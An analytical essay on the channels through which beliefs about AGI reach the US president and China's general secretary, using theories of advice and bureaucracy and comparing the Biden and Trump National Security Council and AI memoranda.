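# How Beliefs About AGI Reach the Leaders of the United States and China

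## The two advisory systems and the evidence about them

The president of the United States and the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party learn about artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly from advisers, agencies, company executives and the news, because neither can personally judge how near it is or how it would affect the balance of power. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Who tells each leader what AGI would do, and does the message change as it is passed on?

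A leader who thinks a rival's AGI would be decisive has more reason to take large risks to stop it, including an attack. In a paper quoted by the newsletter Import AI, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found that such an attack is most likely where leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages.

### The belief and the words for it

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals. Experts disagree about whether AGI would give any state such a lead. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) treat the expectation itself as a hazard, because states that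 expect an overwhelming and lasting advantage from reaching AGI first will race for it, and the race is dangerous whether or not the advantage exists.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues against seeing AGI as a wonder weapon, because adversaries adapt in war and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers hard. Policymakers who accept this have less reason to hurry or to strike first. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider a war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms, and think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one.

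Nobody knows whether AGI would be decisive, so a leader's belief about it can't be checked against the correct answer. An outsider can try to compare the belief with the evidence behind the advice. A channel is any office, person or document through which a claim about AI reaches a head of state. A channel amplifies when it leaves the leader more certain that AGI would be decisive than the channel's own evidence supports, and it damps when it leaves the leader less certain than that evidence supports. Suppose an agency's analysts see a one-in-five chance that the first state with AGI could disable a rival's nuclear forces. A briefer who tells the president that AGI will do this is amplifying, and an official who cuts the item because it sounds like science fiction is damping. A report that matches its evidence does neither, even if it is alarming.

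Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best humans in most fields, but at the end of September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the order borrows its definition from an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, including a spam filter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A federal paper of late 2026 about Super Intelligence therefore doesn't show that its writers expect machines to surpass the best human minds.

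### How word reaches the president

The most regular American channel is the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary of intelligence and analysis. Presidents have received it in some form since 1946, according to *What is the PDB?* by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. CIA analysts write most of it, and briefers take it every day to a couple of dozen senior officials besides the president, as Beth Sanner explained in The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*.

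Sanner briefed Trump in his first term. He did not read the written brief, so she spoke to him two or three times a week, for half an hour to an hour, and combined items from several agencies into a connected account. These sessions became rarer in his second term, when Politico counted 12 in roughly the first hundred days. The White House answered that his national security aides, who get the same brief, keep him informed. If so, he gets much of the intelligence secondhand from them, and Sanner doubts that they have the right incentives. She argued that everyone else who goes to see a president wants to please him, whereas the law requires intelligence officers to report without regard for policy preference. This is a favorable account of her own former job, but she also acknowledged that a superior can easily skew the briefing. A director can tell the briefer to skip an item, or tell the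 president afterward that the analysis is no good.

Policy questions take a longer path, through the National Security Council (NSC), which is both a forum that the president chairs and a staff that prepares its business. Its structure has changed since 2021, and the present rules come from a memorandum that Trump signed on his first day back in office, the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). A question about AI would normally start in a policy coordination committee, where NSC staff chair a meeting of officials of about assistant-secretary rank and work up options. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, makes sure that the analysis is ready for a decision. The cabinet-level Principals Committee then votes. If every voting member present backs the same option or abstains, that counts as consensus, and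 the principals can settle the matter without the president unless one of them thinks he ought to see it. If there is no consensus, the matter goes to the full Council.

As a result, the president may never be asked to consider an assumption that all the principals share, such as that AGI is decades away. The national security adviser has much power over which questions reach the president, because he sets the agenda and the guest list for both the Principals Committee and the Council. The memorandum does not list the president's science adviser as a member, regular attendee or standing invitee. Trump ordered the NSC staff to convey the principals' views and differences to him "with accuracy and fidelity", but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

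The science adviser is based in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Presidents once took scientific advice from people and boards with no legal standing, and Congress established the office in law in 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also reports experts' complaints that the president's council of outside science advisers has too little influence. OSTP still has little power of its own. Dean Ball, its senior policy adviser for AI in 2025, drafted the administration's AI Action Plan and worked in the office building across the street from the White House. He wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that most White House offices can do little more than advise, and that their influence depends on a mandate from above, their usefulness to other people, and their closeness to the president, "real or perceived".

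Cabinet members have a closeness to the president that OSTP staff often lack, and Trump has recently given several of them joint responsibility for AI. On October 4, 2026, he appointed Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The appointment places competing demands on Clayton, who is responsible for neutral intelligence about foreign AI and now also coordinates a policy whose declared aim is to keep America in the lead.

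People can advise a president without holding government office. ABC News noted that Trump had hosted top executives of AI companies at the White House in the week before that announcement. Such executives know the technology better than most officials do, and they stand to gain or lose money depending on what a president believes about it.

### How word reaches the general secretary

In China the party outranks the government, and beliefs about AGI reach the leaders through party bodies. The highest is the Politburo Standing Committee, which the Washington think tank CSIS calls China's top decision-making body. It is part of the larger Politburo, and Xi Jinping heads both as general secretary. Below them, central commissions bring together party leaders and ministries to coordinate policy in a given field. The General Office of the party's Central Committee acts as a secretariat. It organises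 meetings for leaders, gathers and processes information for them, and responds to their instructions, so much of what a leader reads passes through its staff.

Internal reference reports (*neican*), the closest Chinese counterpart to an intelligence brief, are restricted reports that think tanks, universities, advisory bodies and news organisations write for officials. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, which introduces the work of the political scientist Wang Shaoguang, explains that these reports can reach decision-makers directly, without passing through each rank of the bureaucracy. More secret series have fewer readers. According to The China Story, one secret series originally went to members of the Central Committee and the party's top provincial officials, while top-secret material generally goes only to Politburo members and provincial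 party secretaries.

The system exists to give leaders unvarnished truths, in the words of the South China Morning Post's *How China's leaders stay in touch with reality*. These private reports can differ greatly from what the public is told. At the start of the Covid epidemic, Liao Jun, a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, assured the public that the disease did not spread between people, but warned senior officials in a confidential report of a mysterious and dangerous illness, according to AP's *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*. A Chinese scientist's calm about AGI in a newspaper is therefore poor evidence of what the same scientist writes for the Politburo. The internal reports may be becoming less frank, however. Chinese academics and journalists told Kang, who reported the AP story, that candid assessments have become difficult under Xi even in these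 reports.

Chinese leaders respond to reports by writing instructions (*pishi*) on them. China Media Project's *Written Comments* describes how these instructions convey the leader's attitude, approve a course of action and often name the officials who should carry it out, after which the matter takes priority. Leaders write them on three kinds of document: papers from the party's and government's internal networks, including internal reference reports; research from think tanks and universities, whether commissioned by leaders or sent in unasked by experts; and letters from the public. Officials and their secretaries work hard to get material in front of a superior. Some universities and think tanks consider an instruction from a leader at provincial level or above as prestigious as an article in a core academic journal.

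That reward gives experts a reason to write what a leader will want to act on. On AGI, that could be a warning that America is about to gain a decisive lead, or a plan to put AI into factories if the leader has already favored such plans. Which one experts write probably depends on what they have learned about the leader's views from earlier instructions.

Study sessions are more visible. They usually last about two hours. The Politburo hears a lecture, most often from an outside expert, and then the general secretary speaks. Hu Jintao set up the practice soon after he took over the party in 2002, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. Party staff choose the lecturer and work on the lecture with him. One professor who spoke in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be three dress rehearsals. By that account,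 a session mostly formalizes and broadcasts views the leader already holds.

This makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. When Xi's closing remarks resemble the lecturer's published opinions, the lecturer may have persuaded him, or party staff may have picked a lecturer who already agreed with him. The official summaries are little help. The one for the April 2025 session on AI, translated in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, has a single sentence on the lecture, which records that the professor gave a presentation and made recommendations. Nearly all the rest reports what Xi said.

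### What stands in for the briefings

Almost no briefing on AGI is public in either country. According to ODNI, the daily briefs that the CIA has released come from the Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon and Ford administrations, the last of which ended in January 1977. The Chinese state classifies internal reference reports as secrets, according to an AP story carried by infonews.ca. The Politburo does not publish its lectures.

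The Chinese system is more secretive than the American one. Former American officials give interviews and write essays, and Ball recalled learning on his first day that the public could request his unclassified messages under the Freedom of Information Act. Nothing comparable comes out of the General Office, so people guess. The Politburo's meeting on June 30, 2025, about rules for the party's coordinating bodies, fed rumours about Xi's position. China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* collects some of the wilder rumours from that time, including an influencer's claim that Hu Jintao was secretly back in charge.

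Secrecy also makes damping harder to detect than amplifying. An official who exaggerates tends to leave evidence, such as a speech or a phrase that others repeat, but one who keeps an item off the agenda leaves none. Outsiders therefore probably undercount damping in both capitals.

The evidence that remains is indirect:

- Theories of advice and bureaucracy give reasons to expect distortion at particular steps, but they cannot show that it happened with AGI.
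- From presidential directives an outsider learns who may attend, vote and set the agenda, though not what anyone said, and Ball's practice was to settle the main points with each agency before the meeting began.
- Former insiders can describe how the work really ran, but each saw only a corner of it and chooses what to tell (Ball promised his readers no newsworthy anecdotes).
- Published intelligence assessments record what the agencies will put their name to in public, while the classified versions may be more alarmed or less.
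- Tests of AI models establish what a well-informed adviser could have known on a given date, without any sign of whether the result travelled upward.
- In exercises researchers can watch people argue about AGI under pressure, as when RAND's *Infinite Potential* convened a mock Principals Committee to advise on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, but the players answer to no real president.
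- Official readouts, party journals and military writings reveal which line Chinese institutions want others to hear, and leave out most of the disagreement behind it.
- Historical records allow a comparison between what officials reported and what turned out to be true, on other subjects and usually under other leaders.
- A case study can follow one piece of news day by day until a leader acts, yet it can rarely separate one adviser's influence from everything else the leader heard that week.

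## What theories of advice and bureaucracy predict

Political scientists built their theories of advice on wars and diplomatic crises, mostly from the Cold War, so applying them to AGI is an extrapolation. Even so, several of the theories predict which way a message will change on its way to a leader.

### Interests and expertise

The most familiar theory is that advisers push whatever suits their own departments. Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* explains the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 in three ways: as a rational strategic choice, as a product of organizational routines, and as the result of maneuvering among the senior people around the president. Allison called this maneuvering bureaucratic politics and summed it up with the slogan "where you stand depends on where you sit." On this view, a defense ministry that would receive the money for military AI has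 reason to describe AGI as decisive, while a trade ministry whose exporters would be hurt by controls has reason to describe it as ordinary software.

In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) tested the slogan on 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises and found little support for it. He used hand coding and automated text analysis to measure what advisers talked about, how uncertain they were and how aggressive a policy they favored. State Department officials were as likely as Pentagon officials to recommend a more forceful response. The adviser's office did predict the kind of information he gave. Diplomats talked more about the adversary's politics, such as its domestic unity and resolve, and they expressed more uncertainty, because these things are harder to observe than troops and missiles.

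If the same holds for AGI, an office that counts chips and data centers will sound more confident than one that judges whether a rival government would use its lead to coerce others. A president who listens mainly to the first office could become overconfident even if no one lied to him or tried to protect a budget.

*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) concluded from the models' logic that they need substantial reformulation. One difficulty is that leaders choose their advisers and can choose people who agree with them. The advisers' own temperament matters too. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) estimated the hawkishness of 1,134 Cold War decision-makers and found that presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the debate, even after allowing for the president's own disposition. The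 evidence includes 2,685 deliberations between presidents and advisers from 1947 to 1988.

Departmental interest may still matter more for AGI than it did in those crises. Schub leaves out long-term strategy and limits his claim to crises, when a president watches his advisers closely and can dismiss one who misleads him. Much of the advice about AGI concerns budgets, export rules and who will be in charge. On such questions the president probably pays less attention and the departments have more to gain.

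### Conclusions without their evidence

A message can also change when nobody has a motive to change it. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption," in which someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence.

Suppose a government laboratory finds that a Chinese model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, against 50% for the best American model. The margins of error are wide, and one or both models may have seen the tasks before. The laboratory's head reports that the Chinese model is close behind. A departmental memo then puts the two countries roughly level, and the president hears that America has lost its lead. Each statement is a fair summary of the one before, but the president cannot recover what was left out because he never sees the test results.

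The same process can also weaken a claim. If analysts give a sudden Chinese breakthrough a one-in-ten chance, a summary may call it unlikely, and the next summary may leave it out. March and Simon expected more of this summarizing to happen close to the source when the data are complex and the organization has no settled vocabulary for them. AGI fits that description, so everyone higher up may be relying on an inference made by a few technical staff.

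### Pressure from the leader

Intelligence is politicized when its conclusions shift toward what the leader wants to hear. Joshua Rovner argued in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders pressure intelligence agencies mainly when they have publicly committed to a policy and face serious opposition at home, because the agencies' endorsement helps them win support for it. They may apply this pressure openly, or through hints and appointments that analysts learn to interpret.

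Robert Jervis doubted that such pressure explains as much as critics suppose. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he pointed out that the intelligence services of countries opposed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. White House pressure was therefore probably not the main cause of the American error, though it may have made analysts overconfident.

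Even an accurate report can fail to change a leader's mind. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025), a review article, cites Jervis's older finding that decision-makers "fit incoming information into their existing theories and images". It also cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders give most weight to vivid, first-hand impressions, such as those from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence organizations focus on the indicators they specialize in, typically material capabilities. An executive who demonstrates a model in the Oval Office may therefore influence a president more than a careful written estimate does.

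### Letting advisers compete

Alexander George, another political scientist, thought leaders could turn the rivalry between departments to their advantage. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed that the chief executive should do three things: make sure someone argues for each serious option, give extra help to advocates who have fewer resources, and watch for breakdowns in the process before they affect the decision. He called multiple advocacy a "mixed system" because the debate needs central management to stay balanced.

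Resources are very unequal in debates about AGI. An AI company has staff, computing power and unreleased models, while the person arguing against its forecast may be one official with a laptop. Formally inviting both to speak would not meet George's condition. Telling a colleague to argue the other side for form's sake would not be enough either. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, which George later wrote with Eric Stern, concludes that such devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity but is hard to do well.

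Tyler Jost of Brown University has tested a related idea across many countries. Since 1945, states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they started, and Jost, in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), traces many of these failures to the rules that connect a leader with the diplomatic, defense and intelligence bureaucracies. He distinguishes three main kinds of institution:

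- Integrated institutions give officials access to the leader and to one another's information, so that they can check what other agencies tell him.
- Siloed institutions let each agency report to the leader but restrict sharing between agencies. The leader gets plenty of information, and nobody has checked it.
- Fragmented institutions keep officials away from the leader's decisions. They have little reason to look for information that he won't use, and even what they already know may not reach him.

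Mastro notes a fourth, "dictatorial" type, which Jost discusses only briefly because it is rare. Jost's data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than the others to start a crisis and then miss their main objectives, and the type of institution predicted this better than whether the country was a democracy. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, Jost (2023) reports the same pattern within China, in cases from 1962, 1969 and 2001.

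Jost argues that many leaders do without integrated institutions, even if these work better, because well-informed officials are also a threat. They can leak, oppose the leader in public or help to remove him. A leader who fears his officials and cares mostly about domestic policy tends to choose fragmentation. If he faces serious threats abroad, he needs their information more, and siloing is a compromise. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions from one type to another, most of them years after taking office, so a country's type may have changed since 2020.

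In an interview published as ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost said he was "reasonably convinced" that Xi had inherited siloed institutions, mainly because the military reports through its own commission, without vetting by civilian agencies. He thought Trump's first term looked somewhat siloed and that it was too early to judge the second. Mastro goes further and sees Trump's treatment of the bureaucracy as a move toward fragmentation.

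In the same interview, Jost said that officials whom a leader has cut off try to find out what the leader thinks and then look for information that confirms it. If they can do neither, they write something so bland that no outcome can embarrass them. A perfectly rational leader would discount what these officials report, but Jost doubts that real leaders do, since people enjoy hearing that they were right.

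There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to AGI. Leaders choose their own institutions, so some of the difference in outcomes may come from leaders' willingness to be contradicted. More importantly, integration helps by pooling what officials know, and they may know little about AGI. Mastro objects that even in ordinary crises, bureaucrats often have worse information than Jost assumes. Open argument among agencies could at least show a leader how weak the evidence is.

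### When an agency warns, and what a warning is worth

Agencies with the same evidence can give opposite advice because they pay different prices for being wrong. Let p be the probability that an agency's officials give to the claim that AGI would be decisive, and suppose that they must either warn the leader or keep quiet. If they warn and the claim is false, the agency pays the cost of a false alarm, C_fa, perhaps in ridicule or lost credibility. If they keep quiet and the claim is true, it pays the cost of a miss, C_miss, such as the blame for a surprise. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The agency does better to warn when

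p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa, which rearranges to p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad for the agency as a false alarm, it warns the leader once it puts the probability above 10%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it waits until the probability passes 90%. So if two agencies with these opposite incentives both put the probability at 30%, one would warn the leader and the other would not, and each would be acting sensibly given the harm it faces from each error. The harm to the agency may be very different from the harm to the country.

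A leader therefore needs to know how readily an agency warns before he can judge how much to trust its warning. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is 10% confident that AGI would be decisive, and that the agency warns 90% of the time when such a claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. In 1,000 such cases, the agency would warn in 90 of the 100 where the claim is true and in 270 of the 900 where it is false. Only 90 of the 360 warnings would be correct, so one warning should raise the leader's confidence to 25%.

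Now a second report arrives with the same message. If it came from an equally reliable, independent source, it would take him to 50%. If it only repeats the first, he should stay at 25%. A leader who mistakes the repeat for independent confirmation will move to 50% anyway, and a third report would take him to 75%. This could easily happen with AGI. One company's forecast might reach a president in an intelligence brief and again from the company's chief executive, and in China an internal reference report and a Politburo lecture might both rest on the views of the same professor. Siloed institutions make the mistake more likely, because agencies that don't see one another's reports can't notice that they share a source.

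An agency's silence is also evidence. When the agency in the example says nothing, the leader's confidence should fall from 10% to below 2%. A more cautious agency might warn only 30% of the time when the claim is true and 1% of the time when it is false. Its silence should lower his confidence only to about 7%. If he takes that silence as proof that there is nothing to worry about, it will damp his belief more than it should.

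### Predictions for AGI

| Theory | Prediction for AGI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Departmental interest (Allison) | Offices that gain money or authority from an AI race amplify, and offices that lose by it damp | Officials keep the same view of AGI when they move to a department with opposite interests |
| Specialized knowledge (Schub) | Offices that count chips or test models sound surer than those that judge foreign intentions | Political analysts are as confident about AGI as technical staff |
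| Uncertainty absorption (March and Simon) | Error margins and conditions disappear on the way up, and small probabilities drop out | Leaders' papers and speeches keep the odds and caveats of the technical reports |
| Politicized intelligence (Rovner) | Assessments move toward a policy after the leader has publicly committed to it | Agencies contradict the declared policy and their chiefs keep their jobs |
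| Multiple advocacy (George) | Leaders who hear well-equipped advocates on both sides hold less extreme beliefs | Beliefs swing as far after a balanced debate as after a one-sided briefing |
| Institutional design (Jost) | Siloed agencies send up confident claims that nobody has checked, and officials in fragmented systems echo the leader or write blandly | Officials shut out of decisions still send frank reports that contradict the leader |
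| Warning threshold | Agencies that would take the blame for a surprise warn early, and those that would suffer for a false alarm wait | An agency warns no more readily after a surprise that embarrassed it |

Several of these theories can explain the same behavior. A military office that warns early that AGI would be decisive may want a larger budget, or it may fear being blamed for missing a Chinese breakthrough. An outsider could distinguish these motives by finding a case where the warning would cost the office money, such as when the president would fund AI by cutting the office's ships or aircraft. The office should then go quiet if it mainly wants money and keep warning if it mainly fears blame.

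## The National Security Council in presidential directives and officials' accounts

Joe Biden and Donald Trump ran the National Security Council in nearly opposite ways, so comparing them gives a rough test of some of these theories. Biden kept a large staff with its own technology directorate. Trump's White House fired that directorate's senior director in April 2025 and cut the rest of the staff the next month. Each president also signed a memorandum on AI and national security, and both are public except for their classified annexes.

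### Biden's technology staff

The people who shaped Biden's AI policy had argued for tighter controls on technology before they took office. At CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had called for tighter control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire had led research at a commission on AI, created by Congress, that recommended export controls on China in 2021. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the group then took jobs across the NSC and OSTP. They had instructions, some given before the inauguration, to start work on the controls. Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, the title he used at *Global China* (2022), a public Brookings event held a week before the controls came out.

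On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy because he secured the cooperation of several departments. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had called for "as large of a lead as possible" over China in technologies such as AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that he described this lead as a national security imperative. Biden wanted the chip controls to be narrow, but four people who knew of his instructions said he told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly.

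Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, gave his account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He arrived in 2021 with hypotheses about AI and computing power that he thought were sound "but couldn't prove to anyone." Senior officials were busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and Sullivan gave the small group "a lot of rope." This resembles March and Simon's uncertainty absorption. Buchanan thinks events have proved the group right, though he is judging his own work.

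### How that White House talked about AGI

Buchanan also discussed AGI with Ezra Klein of The New York Times in 2025. In a passage quoted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he said Biden's team had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" but would not arrive while they were in office. He said the next administration would have to deal with it for the sake of national security and the economy. Klein found such conversations frustrating. They began with the claim that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, and he wanted to know what the government should do about it.

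Later that year, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies." He and his colleagues had justified the controls by pointing to other uses of the chips, such as nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, before they considered very powerful AI. He said he would never advise a country either to bet its whole future on superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) or to give up preeminence in AI.

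The interviews suggest that some of Biden's staff expected something like AGI but defended their best-known policy on grounds that a skeptic could accept. That was a sensible way to win over other departments, but it means a paper about chips could have reached the president without the forecast that made its drafters care about chips. If so, the process weakened the staff's message, unless someone told Biden about AGI separately. Buchanan says Biden supported the group "at every turn," but that doesn't show what Biden believed about AGI.

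It is also unclear when AGI became a serious subject there. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key officials grew more worried about it after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which came after the first controls. But an article excerpted in Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes a planning exercise that Sullivan ran from the Situation Room in 2022. Officials considered possible outcomes of an AI race with China, from trade wars to real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI. Sullivan has since published eight scenarios for that competition, according to PBS, so he doesn't appear to have settled on a single forecast.

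### The cuts of 2025

Most of the NSC's specialists are career officials on loan from other agencies. On January 22, 2025, Trump's White House told 160 of them to clear their desks, according to *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026). Julia Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs at the time. In early April, the activist Laura Loomer met Trump in the Oval Office and gave him a list of supposed enemies in his administration. The White House then fired several NSC officials, including Curlee. Fortune (2025) reported that it also fired David Feith, whom Trump had appointed senior director for technology and national security.

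The larger reorganization came in late May, a few weeks after Secretary of State Marco Rubio took over as acting national security adviser. Rubio and Trump planned to cut the NSC's staff of about 350 roughly in half and move many of the council's powers to the State and Defense departments, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). A White House official described the NSC to Axios as "the ultimate Deep State." CBS News' *Trump's National Security Council trimmed in restructuring, sources say* reported that the new deputies were Vice President JD Vance's national security adviser and one of Trump's deputy chiefs of staff.

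Accounts differ on how small the NSC became. Curlee counts 186 staff at the end of Biden's term and fewer than 50 policy experts by June 2025. A source quoted in Central Florida Public Media's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* (2025) expected it to return to about its size at the end of Trump's first term, which Curlee puts at roughly 119 policy staff. Some of the gap probably arises because some counts include support staff. *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, Bloomberg, 2025) also reports that the White House was hiring again before the end of 2025.

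The loss of meetings may matter more than the loss of people. By Curlee's account, the new senior directors for China, the Middle East and Russia tried to restart meetings between agencies in early 2025, but the White House chief of staff suspended the meetings. In July 2026 Curlee wrote that regular coordination at assistant-secretary rank had never resumed. On paper, a question about AI starts at that level before it reaches the president. In Jost's terms, the change makes the system less integrated.

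Curlee was one of the people removed and so has reason to judge harshly, but Dean Ball, who liked working under the new arrangement, describes the same shift. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he recalls that after the reorganization anything "vaguely AI-related" passed to him at OSTP by default. OSTP gained standing inside the White House, but without the NSC beside it, it had less leverage with the cabinet departments. Ball also liked that a small staff had fewer turf wars and got ideas to the president through a process that made sense to him.

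### What the two memoranda order

Biden signed Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on October 24, 2024. It required three kinds of yearly report to the president, all delivered through the national security adviser:

- The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called CAISI, was to summarize tests of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems. It also had to judge whether their risks needed mitigation and how good the tests were.
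- The Energy Department was to report on whether such models could help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons.
- Seven departments and offices, including State, Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, were to account for what they had done under the memorandum and plan their next steps.

None of these reports had to address whether AGI would give a state a decisive advantage. They were to cover misuse, accidents and the agencies' own progress. The most closely related item was a test of whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. The first reports were due by July 21, 2025, when Biden had been out of office for six months and Rubio had already cut the NSC. The memorandum was still in force, but its text doesn't establish whether the agencies delivered the reports.

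Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires no report to the president. Along with the science adviser, the national security adviser still reviews a joint strategy for securing AI and is told when an agency keeps using a company that has broken the memorandum's policies. The standard methods for testing AI go to the science adviser and the national cyber director instead. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI.

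| Subject | Memorandum 25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" | Agencies must make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to their staff |
| Rivals | Without action, America "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" | America will secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" |
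| Strategic surprise | Leadership in AI helps with "avoiding strategic surprise" | No mention |
| AGI | No mention | No mention |
| Reports to the president | Three kinds, every year | None |

Neither the public text of Biden's directive nor that of Trump's, NSPM-11, mentions superintelligence or names China. Biden used "decisive edge" only to describe the advantage America had gained from earlier technologies, such as radar and nuclear propulsion. Trump applied "decisive" to AI itself, using a statutory definition of AI that also covers ordinary prediction software. He therefore promised a decisive advantage without claiming that AGI is coming.

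The difference may be mostly rhetorical. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change in the policies themselves. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, points out that Biden sent much of the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards agency, while Trump has brought testing into the national security agencies, a change that affects who informs the president.

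The NSC has an even smaller part in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that Trump signed on June 2. The order mentions the national security adviser once, as someone the Homeland Security secretary must consult about cyber defense directives for civilian agencies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* is therefore nearly right to conclude that the order gives the NSC no role. The section on frontier models doesn't mention the adviser and puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber agency in charge. The NSA's director decides which models the section covers. Horizon says the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting.

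The memoranda and the order cannot show whether Sullivan or Rubio ever told the president in person that AGI was near, who disagreed, or whether the president was persuaded. The absence of the term AGI is only weak evidence that the drafters did not expect it. A classified annex could contain the term, and drafters who expect AGI may prefer words that every agency will accept. Buchanan, who worked on Memorandum 25, told ChinaTalk that its introduction refers to a "paradigm shift" within AI because many defense and intelligence officials would say they had been doing AI since the 1980s. The line was meant to convince them that this was something new.

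### Does a large security staff amplify?

One reading of this history is that a large security staff amplifies beliefs about AGI because it treats AI as a contest with China. Biden's NSC did treat AI that way. Sullivan told The Wire China, without qualification, that frontier AI "will confer strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender to a competitor. When the Commerce Department proposed a looser limit on chip sales in 2023, three other agencies and the White House rejected it.

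However, this is better evidence that the staff thought AI mattered than that they convinced Biden AGI would be decisive. The group's members had also published their views before they were hired, so Sullivan may have chosen people who already agreed with him, as Bendor and Hammond's criticism of Allison would suggest. Biden's wider policy toward China paired competition with restraint, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). The process also held back the most eager officials. Buchanan's view was "always maximalist," but he accepted that Sullivan had to weigh concerns that Buchanan did not.

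The memoranda also provide some evidence against the view that a large NSC inflates beliefs about AI. The larger staff produced the more cautious text, and the promise of a "decisive and enduring" advantage came after the staff was cut. This is only weak evidence, because AI improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026 and the two presidents write very differently.

### Does a thin staff leave the president exposed?

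A thin staff may instead leave the president more exposed to whoever can reach him. The closest comparison is chip sales to China. In 2023, other agencies rejected a looser limit that would have let Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to one it was already selling there. By August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was dealing directly with Trump, and the administration had lifted its own ban on another Nvidia chip in return for a 15% cut of the sales. Some officials told The Wire China that the decision came from a vacuum inside the government, not from a deliberate change of strategy. One compared the situation to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists."

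Company executives had access under Biden too. Sullivan spoke with many of them after the 2022 controls, and Nvidia lobbied hard and mostly lost. But several agencies and a technical staff could then contest what the companies said. Curlee argues that without such a staff the president's choices narrow "without him knowing it." Loomer's visit helped remove the official whose job was to advise on technology.

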